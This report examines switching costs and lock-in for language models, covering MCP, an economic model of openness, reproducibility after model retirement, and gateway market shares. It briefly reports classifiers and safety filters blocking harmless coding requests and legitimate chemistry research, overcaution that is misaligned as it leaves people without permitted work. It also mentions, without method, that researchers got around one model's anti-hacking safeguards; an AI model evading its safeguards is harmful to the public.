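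The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is an interface of this kind. A shop that wants its assistant to check stock sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools, what each does and what input it needs. The application passes this list to the model. When the model generates a request for the number of blue shirts left, the application sends it to the server and returns the result to the model. The server works the same way whichever model generated the request, so the shop can replace the model and keep the server.

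OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025. That December, Anthropic gave it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which brings it close to an open standard in the strict sense. But MCP standardises only the connection. Models differ in how well they pick the right tool, and tool descriptions act as prompts, so the shop still has to test the new model.

Many suppliers have copied OpenAI's Chat Completions format, and versions of Anthropic's and Google's APIs accept it too. A simple application may therefore need only a new address, API key and model name to switch suppliers. But OpenAI still controls the original format and can put new features in other interfaces, which competitors then have to copy as well. Applications that use only the basic features are therefore the easiest to move.

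These interfaces also make it easier to switch between closed models. A customer that moves from GPT to Claude can keep its MCP servers and much of its code, even though it never had access to either model's weights.

### Cloud contracts and chips

Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud company in return for a discount. Suppose a hospital still has to spend $300,000 with a cloud company that doesn't offer the closed model the hospital wants. Anything it pays for that model elsewhere comes on top of the $300,000. If it instead runs an open-weight model on chips rented from its existing cloud company, the rent counts towards the $300,000. Open weights don't shorten the contract or reduce the charge for moving data out. Some developers of closed models give customers a similar choice by selling through several clouds, as Anthropic does with Claude.

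Weights are numbers, so they can run on any chip with enough memory and suitable software. Much of that software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Widely used tools such as PyTorch also support other makers' chips, which makes common models easier to move. But a team that has written its own high-speed CUDA code must rewrite and test it before using AMD chips.

A customer who uses an API doesn't have this problem because the supplier chooses the chips. A company that leaves a closed supplier to run its own model may therefore depend less on the model's developer but more on a chip maker.

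### When a move pays for itself

Suppose moving to a rival model costs a company $30,000 and saves it $4,000 a month. The move pays for itself in 7.5 months, and after a year the company is $18,000 ahead. But if its old supplier would have matched the rival's price after six months, the move saves only $24,000, and the company loses $6,000.

New releases complicate the decision. Suppose the company expects an even cheaper model in three months, which would save $6,000 a month compared with the one it has now. Over two years, its choices look like this:

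| Plan | Net saving if every move costs $30,000 | Net saving if a second move costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Move now and stay | $66,000 | $66,000 |
| Wait three months, then move | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Move now and again in three months | $78,000 | $98,000 |

Waiting is best if every move costs the full amount. In the last column, $20,000 of the cost of the first move pays for tests and adaptable software that the company can use again, so moving twice is slightly better than waiting. If a better model is always three months away, a company that keeps waiting never saves anything, and the table does not include this risk.

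Leaving a closed supplier can be easier when the supplier retires the model a company uses, because the company has to move anyway. If adjusting to the same supplier's next model would cost $20,000, switching to the rival costs only $10,000 more, which the company recovers in two and a half months. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. A customer who has set up that comparison can add a competitor's model without much extra work.

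Lower switching costs may also benefit customers who never leave. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a customer who monitors an AI supplier for harm. When switching costs are high, the customer monitors less because it can do little about what it finds, so the supplier has less reason to prevent harm. In their example, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1, on the model's own scale, lowers the chance of harm from 37% to 27%. Adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why easier switching may not be enough by itself.

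### Which network effects exist

Network effects could keep customers with a popular model even if switching cost nothing. Direct network effects, like those of telephones, are weak for language models. A lawyer who asks Claude to summarise a contract gets much the same summary however many other people use Claude, and can send it to a colleague who uses Gemini. Heavy use can even make a service worse by slowing its answers.

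Shared tools and published derivatives have stronger effects. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published Qwen derivatives. Someone who wants a Qwen model for medical notes may find that another team has already made one, which makes Qwen more attractive. But the count measures uploads to one site, and many of those models may have few users.

LlamaFactory, a free fine-tuning tool, supports more than 100 language models, so many of the skills and programs that people develop with Alibaba's Qwen also work with other suppliers' models. DeepSeek built one of its models from Qwen2.5-32B, and LlamaFactory supports both. A company that switches between them can keep much of its training setup, but it still has to retrain its adapters and test the result.

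Usage data could create a third kind of network effect. A developer with many users sees more requests and failures, which may help it improve the model and attract more users. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) build this loop into a theory of the AI market and warn that it could lock in an inferior technology, though they note that rapid progress may prevent any firm from dominating for long. They assume that data grows with the number of users and don't measure how much the extra data improves a model.

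Open weights weaken this loop for the developer, because a company that runs its own copy of the model doesn't have to send any data back. The company still learns from its own users. Makers of code assistants, for example, can record which suggestions programmers accept and use that record to adjust prompts and tests to the model they have. Some of what they learn is useful only with that model.

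### How a developer may use openness to keep a customer

Xu and colleagues built a model of how this learning affects a developer's decisions. The version of November 2026 has an incumbent developer, a deployer that turns the developer's model into an application, the application's users, and an entrant with a rival model. It covers two periods:

1. In the first period, the incumbent sets a fee and decides how open to be. The deployer chooses how much effort to put into adapting the model, and people use the application more if it is better.
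2. In the second period, the entrant arrives. Both developers make new offers, and the deployer picks one of the two models and adapts it.

Openness, written η, covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including its weights, documentation, tools and licence. Adapting the incumbent's model to quality Q in the first period costs the deployer cQ²/(1 + η₁), where c sets the general level of costs. The deployer earns θ for each unit of use and pays the fee w, and use equals quality. Its profit is therefore

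(θ − w)Q − cQ² / (1 + η₁)

which is highest when

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w) / 2c

A lower fee and greater openness both lead the deployer to put in more effort.

In the second period, both developers charge the same low fee and open their models fully, so the deployer's choice depends on what happened earlier. If it stays, its experience divides the cost of adaptation by 1 + kQ₁, where k is the strength of learning. If it leaves, the information and tools that the incumbent published in the first period help it adapt the rival's model, and divide the cost by 1 + η₁. The deployer stays if

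kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges a high fee, opens its model fully and lets the deployer leave after the first period. Under Defend, it also charges a high fee but limits openness just enough that the deployer stays. Under Dominate, it charges a low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains a lot of experience. It can then be more open than under Defend without losing the deployer.

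The best strategy depends on k. With values that the paper uses for illustration (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5), the formulas give these results:

| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period effort | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.92 |
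| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 9.49 |

Openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. At k = 0.10, the deployer gains so little from experience that the incumbent could keep the deployer only by being almost closed, and would then earn only 6.79. At 0.20, keeping the deployer becomes slightly more profitable than letting it go, so the incumbent cuts openness sharply. As k rises further, the deployer's experience offsets more of the help that published information gives the rival, so the incumbent can be more open. Above about 0.24, the incumbent gains enough later business to justify giving up the high fee at the start.

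### How an openness mandate can lower welfare

Suppose a government requires the incumbent to be fully open from the beginning. The deployer will then leave in the second period, so the incumbent has no reason to charge a low fee and always chooses Harvest. Welfare here means the combined profits of the two developers and the deployer, plus the benefit to users. With the same values as before, it comes to:

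| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy without a mandate | Welfare without a mandate | Welfare with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 158.7 | 154.2 |

At k = 0.26, the mandate leads the incumbent to raise its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13, even though the model is now slightly easier to adapt, and first-period welfare falls by 13.0. In the second period, the deployer moves to a rival whose model is easier to adapt because of the published information, and welfare rises by 8.4, leaving a net loss of 4.6. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

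The trap is small in this example. It appears only when k is above about 0.257, and the model covers only values below 0.267, because at higher values full openness might not make the deployer leave. Under Defend, by contrast, the mandate nearly triples welfare.

The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to a rival's model. In an extension of the model, experience with the incumbent divides the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + k̂Q₁, where k̂ is smaller than k. This makes the deployer harder to keep, so the incumbent may give up on Dominate even without a mandate. A deployer who leaves also takes useful knowledge along, which improves the outcome under a mandate. With the values above, Xu and colleagues find that the trap disappears once k̂ exceeds about 0.005, less than a fiftieth of the 0.26 in the last row of the table.

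### The assumptions behind the openness trap

Xu and colleagues have in mind a developer such as Alibaba, which publishes Qwen's weights but also charges companies to run Qwen for them. Their model leaves out both other hosts and customers who run the weights themselves. If the developer raised its fee, a customer with a permissive licence could move the same AI model to another host. The trap is therefore more plausible for an AI model that outsiders can study and adapt but can't freely host, such as Mistral Large 4.

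Several other assumptions favour the result. The incumbent can charge only one of two fees, and the entrant always charges the lower one. The deployer considers only its profit in the current period when deciding how much effort to make. The two models are equally capable, whereas in practice a much better new model may win over a customer who has experience with the old one. Even a small change in computing costs can reverse the mandate's effect on welfare. In another example with k at 0.26, the mandate lowers welfare if computing is free to the deployer but raises it if computing costs 5% of the deployer's revenue per unit of use.

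All of this is theory. Xu and colleagues haven't estimated k or k̂ from real companies, but they propose an experiment that would. Researchers would randomly assign similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then ask them to adapt either that model or a rival model to the same standard. Suppose adapting either model costs $12,000 without practice. If practice cut the cost to $8,000 for the familiar model but only to $11,000 for the rival, most of what the teams learned would be specific to the familiar model. If both costs fell to $8,000, everything they learned would transfer to the rival.

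## Are researchers locked in to particular models or suppliers?

Scientists as a group are not locked in to GPT, the early leader among language models. Its share of papers has nearly halved since 2023. But a project that uses a closed model still depends on the supplier, which can change the model, retire it or cut off access before anyone has checked the result.

### How concentrated are researchers' choices?

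For papers that rely on a single model family, the HHI can show how widely researchers have spread their choices. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, GPT had 80.9% of these papers in 2023, which contributed 80.9² = 6,545 points to that year's index. The remaining 19.1% could have added at most 365 points, if all those papers used one other family.

For the first half of 2026, the calculation looks like this:

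| Family | Share of all single-family papers (%) | Squared | Share of the open-weight ones (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2 | 1,954 | | |
| Qwen | 22.0 | 484 | 49.9 | 2,494 |
| Llama | 8.6 | 74 | 19.5 | 379 |
| Gemini | 6.2 | 38 | | |
| Claude | 4.0 | 16 | | |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 | 9 | 6.8 | 46 |
| Gemma | 1.9 | 4 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Mistral | 0.8 | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss | 0.7 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
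| Kimi | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 91.5 | 2,580 | 84.1 | 2,943 |

The table leaves out smaller families, which had 8.5% of all the papers and 15.9% of the open-weight ones. They would add almost nothing to the HHI if many families split those shares, but 72 points overall and 254 for open-weight papers if a single family had them all. The HHI is therefore about 2,580 to 2,650 for all families, and about 2,940 to 3,200 for open-weight families alone.

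Concentration has fallen by about 60% in three years. Slightly fewer than four families of equal size would produce an index of 2,600. The 2023 index was well above the 5,000 that two equal families would produce. Grouping the families by developer, which combines gpt-oss with OpenAI's other models and Gemma with Google's, raises the lower estimate for 2026 only from 2,580 to about 2,665.

These figures are based on papers rather than sales. A laboratory that downloads Qwen may pay Alibaba nothing, and a paper that cost $5 in API fees counts as much as one that cost $50,000. The American merger threshold of 1,800 is therefore only a rough guide here, although the 2026 figures all exceed it.

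Half of the open-weight choices are Qwen, so they are concentrated, but the closed choices are even more so. GPT accounts for about 79% of the papers that did not use an open-weight family, which alone gives a concentration index above 6,200. Gemini and Claude together have only 10.2% of all single-family papers, so most of the share that GPT lost went to open-weight models.

Dunivin concludes that scientific dependence is being "distributed rather than dissolved". This fairly describes who supplies the models, but researchers depend less on a supplier when they can download its model. A laboratory that uses GPT needs OpenAI for every request, while one that has downloaded Qwen needs Alibaba only for the next version.

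### Did laboratories switch, or did new ones arrive?

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, every newcomer chooses the leader once its lead is large enough. GPT accounted for four-fifths of the papers that used only one model family in 2023, but its share later fell, so any network effects it had were too weak to maintain that share as rivals improved.

However, this does not show that any laboratory switched, because Dunivin counted papers and did not follow the same authors over time. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each published one single-family paper in 2023, and 809 of them used GPT. By 2026, all 1,000 still use the same family, but 3,000 new laboratories have joined them, and 960 of these (32%) use GPT. GPT's share is now (809 + 960) / 4,000 = 44.2%, which matches the observed figure even though no laboratory has switched. Switching costs could be very high for the original laboratories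 without showing up in the HHI.

One way to test for lock-in would be to find authors who published papers using a single model family in both periods and count how many switched families. Dunivin has released identifiers for the papers, so the main task would be matching authors. A high rate of switching would be good evidence that switching is easy. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because researchers also stay with a family when they are satisfied with it.

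Many researchers could probably switch models easily. Of the 2026 papers, 64% used several model families, and those papers used 3.5 on average. A team that runs GPT, Qwen and Llama side by side already has the accounts, software and tests it would need to drop one of them.

But teams that add other models often keep GPT as well, which Dunivin attributes to GPT's role as a standard point of comparison. This is a modest network effect, because GPT becomes more useful for comparison as more published studies include it.

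The pattern is especially strong in computational linguistics. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) searched 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for the models they used. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 95% used one from OpenAI. Dong and colleagues also warn that sound work may suffer in peer review if it lacks the newest models. Researchers who are free to choose any model for their main experiment can therefore still feel obliged to pay for a particular one.

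### How long do researchers keep using a language model?

Researchers locked in to a particular model would keep using it long after better ones came out. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) examines how quickly they move on. Trišović found 108,514 papers citing the 62 language models she selected. She used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the citations, as in her earlier work with colleagues, and 22,504 of the papers counted as adopters.

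For each model, Trišović counted the adopting papers per year and divided by the number in the model's best year, so that famous and obscure models could be compared. She then fitted a curve:

adoption = β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × age²

If β₂ is negative, adoption rises and then falls, peaking at an age of −β₁ / (2β₂). For models released in 2022, β₁ is 1.05 and β₂ is −0.26, so adoption peaks at 1.05 / 0.52, or about two years after release. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its adoption stays at or above half of its peak.

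Adoption rose and fell in this way for 57 of the 62 models, and the peak came earlier for each new group:

| Year of release | Age at peak adoption |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 years |
| 2020 | 3.4 years |
| 2021 | 2.9 years |
| 2022 | 2.0 years |
| 2023 | 1.5 years |

Across individual models, each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to the peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, lifespan falls to 35% of its original length over four years (0.77⁴). If a typical 2019 model stayed in wide use for six years, a typical 2023 model would last about two.

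Newer models probably do reach peak adoption sooner, but the headline estimate of a 27% annual reduction in time to peak may be too high. A model released in 2023 has had little time to show a late peak. Trišović also excluded three models whose adoption was still rising, one each from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and leaving out models that are slow to peak can make the group appear to peak sooner than it does. When she kept only models with at least four years of data, the annual reduction was 18%. The estimate for 2023 is the weakest because each of those models has only three yearly counts, and a curve of this type can pass exactly through any three points.

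Such fast turnover is strong evidence against lock-in to individual models. Of the 55 models in the comparison of model types, 53 had open weights, so researchers could have kept using them for free, and no supplier could have forced them to switch. The other two are too few to show whether closed models stay in use for more or less time than open ones. Switching models also doesn't necessarily mean switching suppliers, since a researcher who replaces GPT-3 with GPT-4 is still an OpenAI customer.

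The result applies only to language models. Trišović and colleagues found that these were the most-used type of foundation model only in psychology, economics and linguistics.

### What fast turnover costs

Researchers have to do new testing each time they change models. Trišović expects this to burden social scientists, humanities scholars and poorer institutions most, because well-funded laboratories can more easily pay for repeated changes. Changing models also makes replication less likely, since a team that wants to repeat a three-year-old experiment has to use a model that most of its colleagues have abandoned.

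Switching models is hardest for researchers who measure something over many years. Suppose a team has used one model since 2023 to rate how hostile newspaper articles are towards immigrants. If it changes models in 2027 and the ratings go up, the newspapers could have become more hostile, or the new model could give higher ratings to the same articles. The team can check by running both models on the same articles, then correct for any difference.

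The team can make that comparison at any time if it has saved the model's weights, but with a closed model it has to do so before the supplier's shutdown date, or give up the old series and rate every article again with the new model. This team is more tied to its model than the fall in GPT's share suggests, because the value of its data comes from measuring everything the same way.

### Silent changes

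The supplier of a closed model can change it without changing its name. Trišović cites research by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within three months. A psychologist who used one of these models to assess half of her participants' essays in March and the rest in June could have mistaken that change for a difference between the participants.

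As a partial remedy, suppliers offer snapshots, which are model versions with a fixed date in their names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. But of the 56,359 mentions of closed models that Dong and colleagues collected, only 14% gave an exact snapshot. If someone repeats an experiment reported without one and gets a different answer, they can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the model has changed.

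A researcher may reach the same model through its developer, a cloud company or a reseller, and each may use different default settings. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that some services supply a different model from the one they advertise. This can happen with open-weight models too, if the researcher uses a hosting service instead of running the model themselves.

### Retired versions

A snapshot keeps an experiment repeatable only until the supplier retires that snapshot. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the provider withdrew four of the eight model variants tested on 15 July, a month after the measurements, so the study can no longer be run as specified. The paper also describes a study by Johnson and Obradovich that used OpenAI's text-davinci-003. After OpenAI withdrew that model, other researchers could still inspect the data and code but could not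 resubmit the prompts.

How common is this? OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the retirement, and "shutdown" once the model has stopped accepting requests. Dong and colleagues compared the 20,575 papers that used closed models with the suppliers' records for June 2026:

| Status of the closed models in a paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
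| At least one shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The 71.6% figure mostly reflects a future problem, because a deprecated model still works until its shutdown date. For 6.6% of papers, nobody can repeat any of the closed-model experiments through an official service. For some other papers, researchers can still repeat only some of those experiments.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. When a paper named only "GPT-4" or a similar family, Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole family, but suppliers sometimes retire one snapshot and keep others. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o for shutdown on 23 October 2026, although GPT-4o as a whole had no retirement date at the time. Names as vague as "ChatGPT" could not be dated, so the count misses some affected papers. The count also predates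 the October shutdowns, which were to include several snapshots of GPT-4, the closed model that appears in the most papers.

Medical research is more exposed. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined the abstracts of 5,242 papers that applied one of the 50 most common language models. Commercial closed models made up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. In 41.6% of mentions, the supplier had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years of publication.

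Suppliers can retire a model before journals publish the studies that used it. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. Of the 172 papers that named it, 57 appeared after it was retired. Researchers had presumably run those experiments while the model was available, but readers could not repeat them.

Incomplete reporting, as well as model retirement, can prevent researchers from repeating a study. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that studies based on language models largely suffer from the same problems as other research in the field. Eight of the studies it examined identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", so keeping every old model online would not help anyone repeat them.

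### Withdrawn access

A government can also cut researchers off from a model that its supplier wants to keep selling. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the US government had ordered the company to block both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both for every customer and kept its other models available.

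The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic says that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, DW). It had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did, and passes whatever it blocks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when this happens, but a researcher who tested Fable 5's debugging on 10 June and again on 2 July could have got different scores even if its weights had not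 changed.

The suspension probably did little damage to science, since few studies could have depended on a model that was three days old. An order against a model that laboratories had used for two years would do far more damage. Researchers who had downloaded an open-weight model would still have working copies, because neither its developer nor a government can switch them off remotely.

Suppliers also restrict access by subject. Dong and colleagues note that safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse can block legitimate scientists in those fields, and that few people outside large companies can get an unfiltered version. The safeguards address real dangers, but a chemist whose requests are blocked has to find another model or work without one.

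### What saved weights preserve

Someone who has a model's weights, the software that runs them and the original settings can give the model the same inputs ten years later and expect nearly the same answers. Small differences in how chips and programs round numbers may still change a few answers. The weights are rarely too large to store. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights account for 44% of the open-weight mentions with a known size in the ACL Anthology. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes.

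Authors still have to say which model file they used. Dong and colleagues found no parameter count in 19% of the open-weight mentions, so a reader might not know whether "Llama 3" meant the 8-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter version. Somebody also has to keep a copy of the file, because a host can stop offering an open-weight model as easily as OpenAI can retire a closed one. Wolfrath and colleagues suggest archiving the weights alongside the paper.

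A model's weights don't show what data it was trained on. If an open-weight model passes a medical exam, another team can download it and confirm the score, but without the training data they may be unable to tell whether the model had already seen the questions. If it had, the second team's score would be inflated in the same way as the first.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for large models. Dong and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how unevenly institutions use each type of model. The index is 0 if all institutions have equal shares of use and approaches 1 if one institution accounts for all of it. In 2026, it was 0.90 for open-weight models with more than 70 billion weights, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for both closed models and open-weight models with up to 10 billion weights. Use of large open-weight models is therefore more concentrated in a few institutions than use of closed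 models, even though the open-weight models are free to download and the closed models charge for every request.

Richer countries also tend to use open-weight models more. Countries whose papers used open-weight language models ten percentage points more often had a GDP per person 20% to 33% higher, depending on the year. The link with income was weakest for closed models, which fits the fact that a laboratory can use them through an API without buying chips. These are correlations, though, and rich countries differ in many other ways.

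Researchers who still have a model's files may be unable to repeat an old experiment with it. The model may need software that no longer runs on current machines, and the student who knew how to set up the experiment may have left. Papers should therefore include their prompts, code and settings as well as the model's name.

Researchers who have to use a closed model can plan ahead to limit the harm to their study when the model is retired. Dong and colleagues propose that every paper state what will still be possible once that happens. Researchers could publish all of the model's raw answers, repeat the experiment with a named open-weight model, or admit that exact replication will be impossible. Raw answers let readers check whether the conclusions follow from them, but not whether the model would produce similar answers again. An open-weight comparison keeps part of the experiment repeatable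 but requires some extra computing.

Dunivin points out that technical reproducibility does not give researchers an incentive to replicate a study or ensure that anyone will. A young researcher who spends two months rerunning a 2023 experiment on an archived copy of Llama 2 may confirm the result and still have trouble publishing it.

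## Have open weights made the wider AI market less concentrated?

Open-weight models now handle much of the traffic in the wider market for language models, but receive far less of the money. The best public figures come from gateways, which let applications send requests to many companies' models through one API. On the two gateways that publish detailed figures, open-weight models processed more than 70% of tokens by the autumn of 2026, but customers still spent most of their money on closed models.

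### The market in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied daily data from the gateway OpenRouter for May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, the ten biggest developers' closed models brought in $4.2 million, most of it for Anthropic, while their open models brought in $142,000.

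Buyers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. The open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model's score fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

Competition between hosts helps to explain the low prices. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, whereas only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Even when a closed model has several hosts, they may not compete on price. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, and all charged the same price.

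Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones with similar prices and test scores. For example, a large Qwen model beat GPT-4.1 on GPQA and a programming test at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. The overall gap was no longer statistically significant when Nagle and Yue let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models.

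### Where the $25 billion comes from

Nagle and Yue estimated that buyers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that cost less and scored higher on tests. For each week from June to August, they checked whether each closed model on OpenRouter had such an alternative on a given test. On average across four tests, 92% of closed models had one, and those closed models processed 79% of the tokens that went through closed models. Moving all of that use to the open alternatives would have cut the total bill on OpenRouter by a median of 70.6%, with a range of around 57% to 80% depending on the test and on which alternative buyers picked.

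To apply this percentage to the whole market, they needed its size. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, had surveyed technical leaders at 150 companies and put spending on language model APIs at $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth, which gave $35.1 billion for 2025, and 70.6% of that is $24.8 billion. Their appendix also shows two slower growth curves that fit the same figures. At the same percentage, the savings would be much smaller:

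| Assumed growth | Second half of 2025 | Whole of 2025 | Saving at 70.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $26.7 billion | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Power law | $16.5 billion | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Linear | $12.8 billion | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |

Two other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's estimated API revenue, put the market at $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion, which would make the saving larger. All these estimates assume that buyers elsewhere behave like those on OpenRouter, although OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less.

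Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimated saving also leaves out the cost of switching. The estimate assumes that closed developers would keep their prices the same while losing most of their customers. Much of the saving would come out of those developers' revenue, so it is not a net gain to the economy. Buyers could also have saved some of the money by moving to newer, cheaper closed models. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and so has an interest in a large estimate.

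### Why buyers pay more

Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons for choosing closed models, but their data can't distinguish between them. Some reasons are mistaken beliefs. For example, Nagle told Eastwood that some companies fear an open model will make their private data public, which doesn't happen if they run it on their own servers. Other companies haven't noticed that a cheaper open model now performs as well.

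But many buyers have good reasons not to switch. Switching takes work, and a bank or hospital may need a supplier that accepts legal responsibility for failures. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that customers buy a whole service, including tools, computing capacity and guarantees, and that published weights are only one part of it. A host can provide some of the rest for an open-weight model, but the customer then has to trust the host.

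Small differences in quality can also be worth a lot. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps without an error. A closed model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of its tasks (0.99²⁰), while an open model with 97% accuracy finishes only 54%. If the closed model costs $5 a task and the open one $1, the better choice depends on what a failure costs:

| Cost of repairing a failed task | Average total cost, closed | Average total cost, open |
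|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5.91 | $3.28 |
| $30 | $10.46 | $14.69 |

A company that sorts customer emails may be in the first row, and one that changes a payment system's software may be in the second. Nagle and Yue compared models on one test at a time and counted an open model as better if it scored higher on that test, so it could still have been worse at the buyer's task.

### How far open models had come by late 2026

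OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports, from the company's own figures, that open-weight models' share of tokens processed rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, reports a similar change on its own gateway. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites a rise in the open-weight share from 11% in April to 62% in August, but the 62% was a single-day record, set on 22 August. For August as a whole, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives open-weight models 56% of tokens and 14% of estimated spending. In October, heise online (2026) reported that their share of tokens had passed 70% for the first time.

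| Gateway and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73% to 78% | Just over 25% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

Both companies sell services that make it easy to switch between models, so they benefit when customers use many of them. Their customers may also be unusually willing to switch. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai in its open-weight figures. It leaves out Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the true open-weight share on Vercel's gateway is probably somewhat higher.

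The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) puts three providers' share of API use by American enterprises at about 88%. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and gains if readers worry about dependence on closed ones. The estimate comes from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. If three firms hold 88% of a market, its HHI is at least 2,581, well above the American threshold of 1,800.

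These figures can all be right. Menlo's estimate covers large American companies, many of which buy directly from a model developer or through a cloud company, and it predates most of the growth on Vercel's gateway. Both gateways also serve small firms and developers in other countries.

New customers could account for much of the growth, because OpenRouter handled 25 times as many tokens as in the year before. The growth therefore doesn't by itself show that existing customers switched models. Vercel's figures are more useful for measuring switching because some of them follow the same customers. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. This is good evidence that heavy users of a gateway can switch, but not that a bank with one supplier and a long contract could.

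### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a company uses an open-weight model for routine work and a closed one for difficult decisions. It sends 90 million tokens to the open model at $0.20 per million and 10 million to the closed model at $5:

| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 90 million (90%) | 10 million (10%) |
| Spending | $18 (26%) | $50 (74%) |
| Customers who use it | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
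| Downloads by the customer | 1, or none if a host runs it | None |

Agents weigh heavily in token counts because they send earlier instructions and results back to the model at each step. On OpenRouter, the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 54% of spending and only 21% of requests.

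Spending is a better guide to who earns money, but money spent on an open-weight model often goes to a host rather than the developer, and a customer that runs the model on its own computers pays nothing for it. The share of customers using a model shows how widely it has spread but not how much they rely on it. In June, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research, yet these models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens. Downloads are the weakest measure of use, because one company may download a model once and answer a million requests with it, while another's software may download a new copy every time it restarts.

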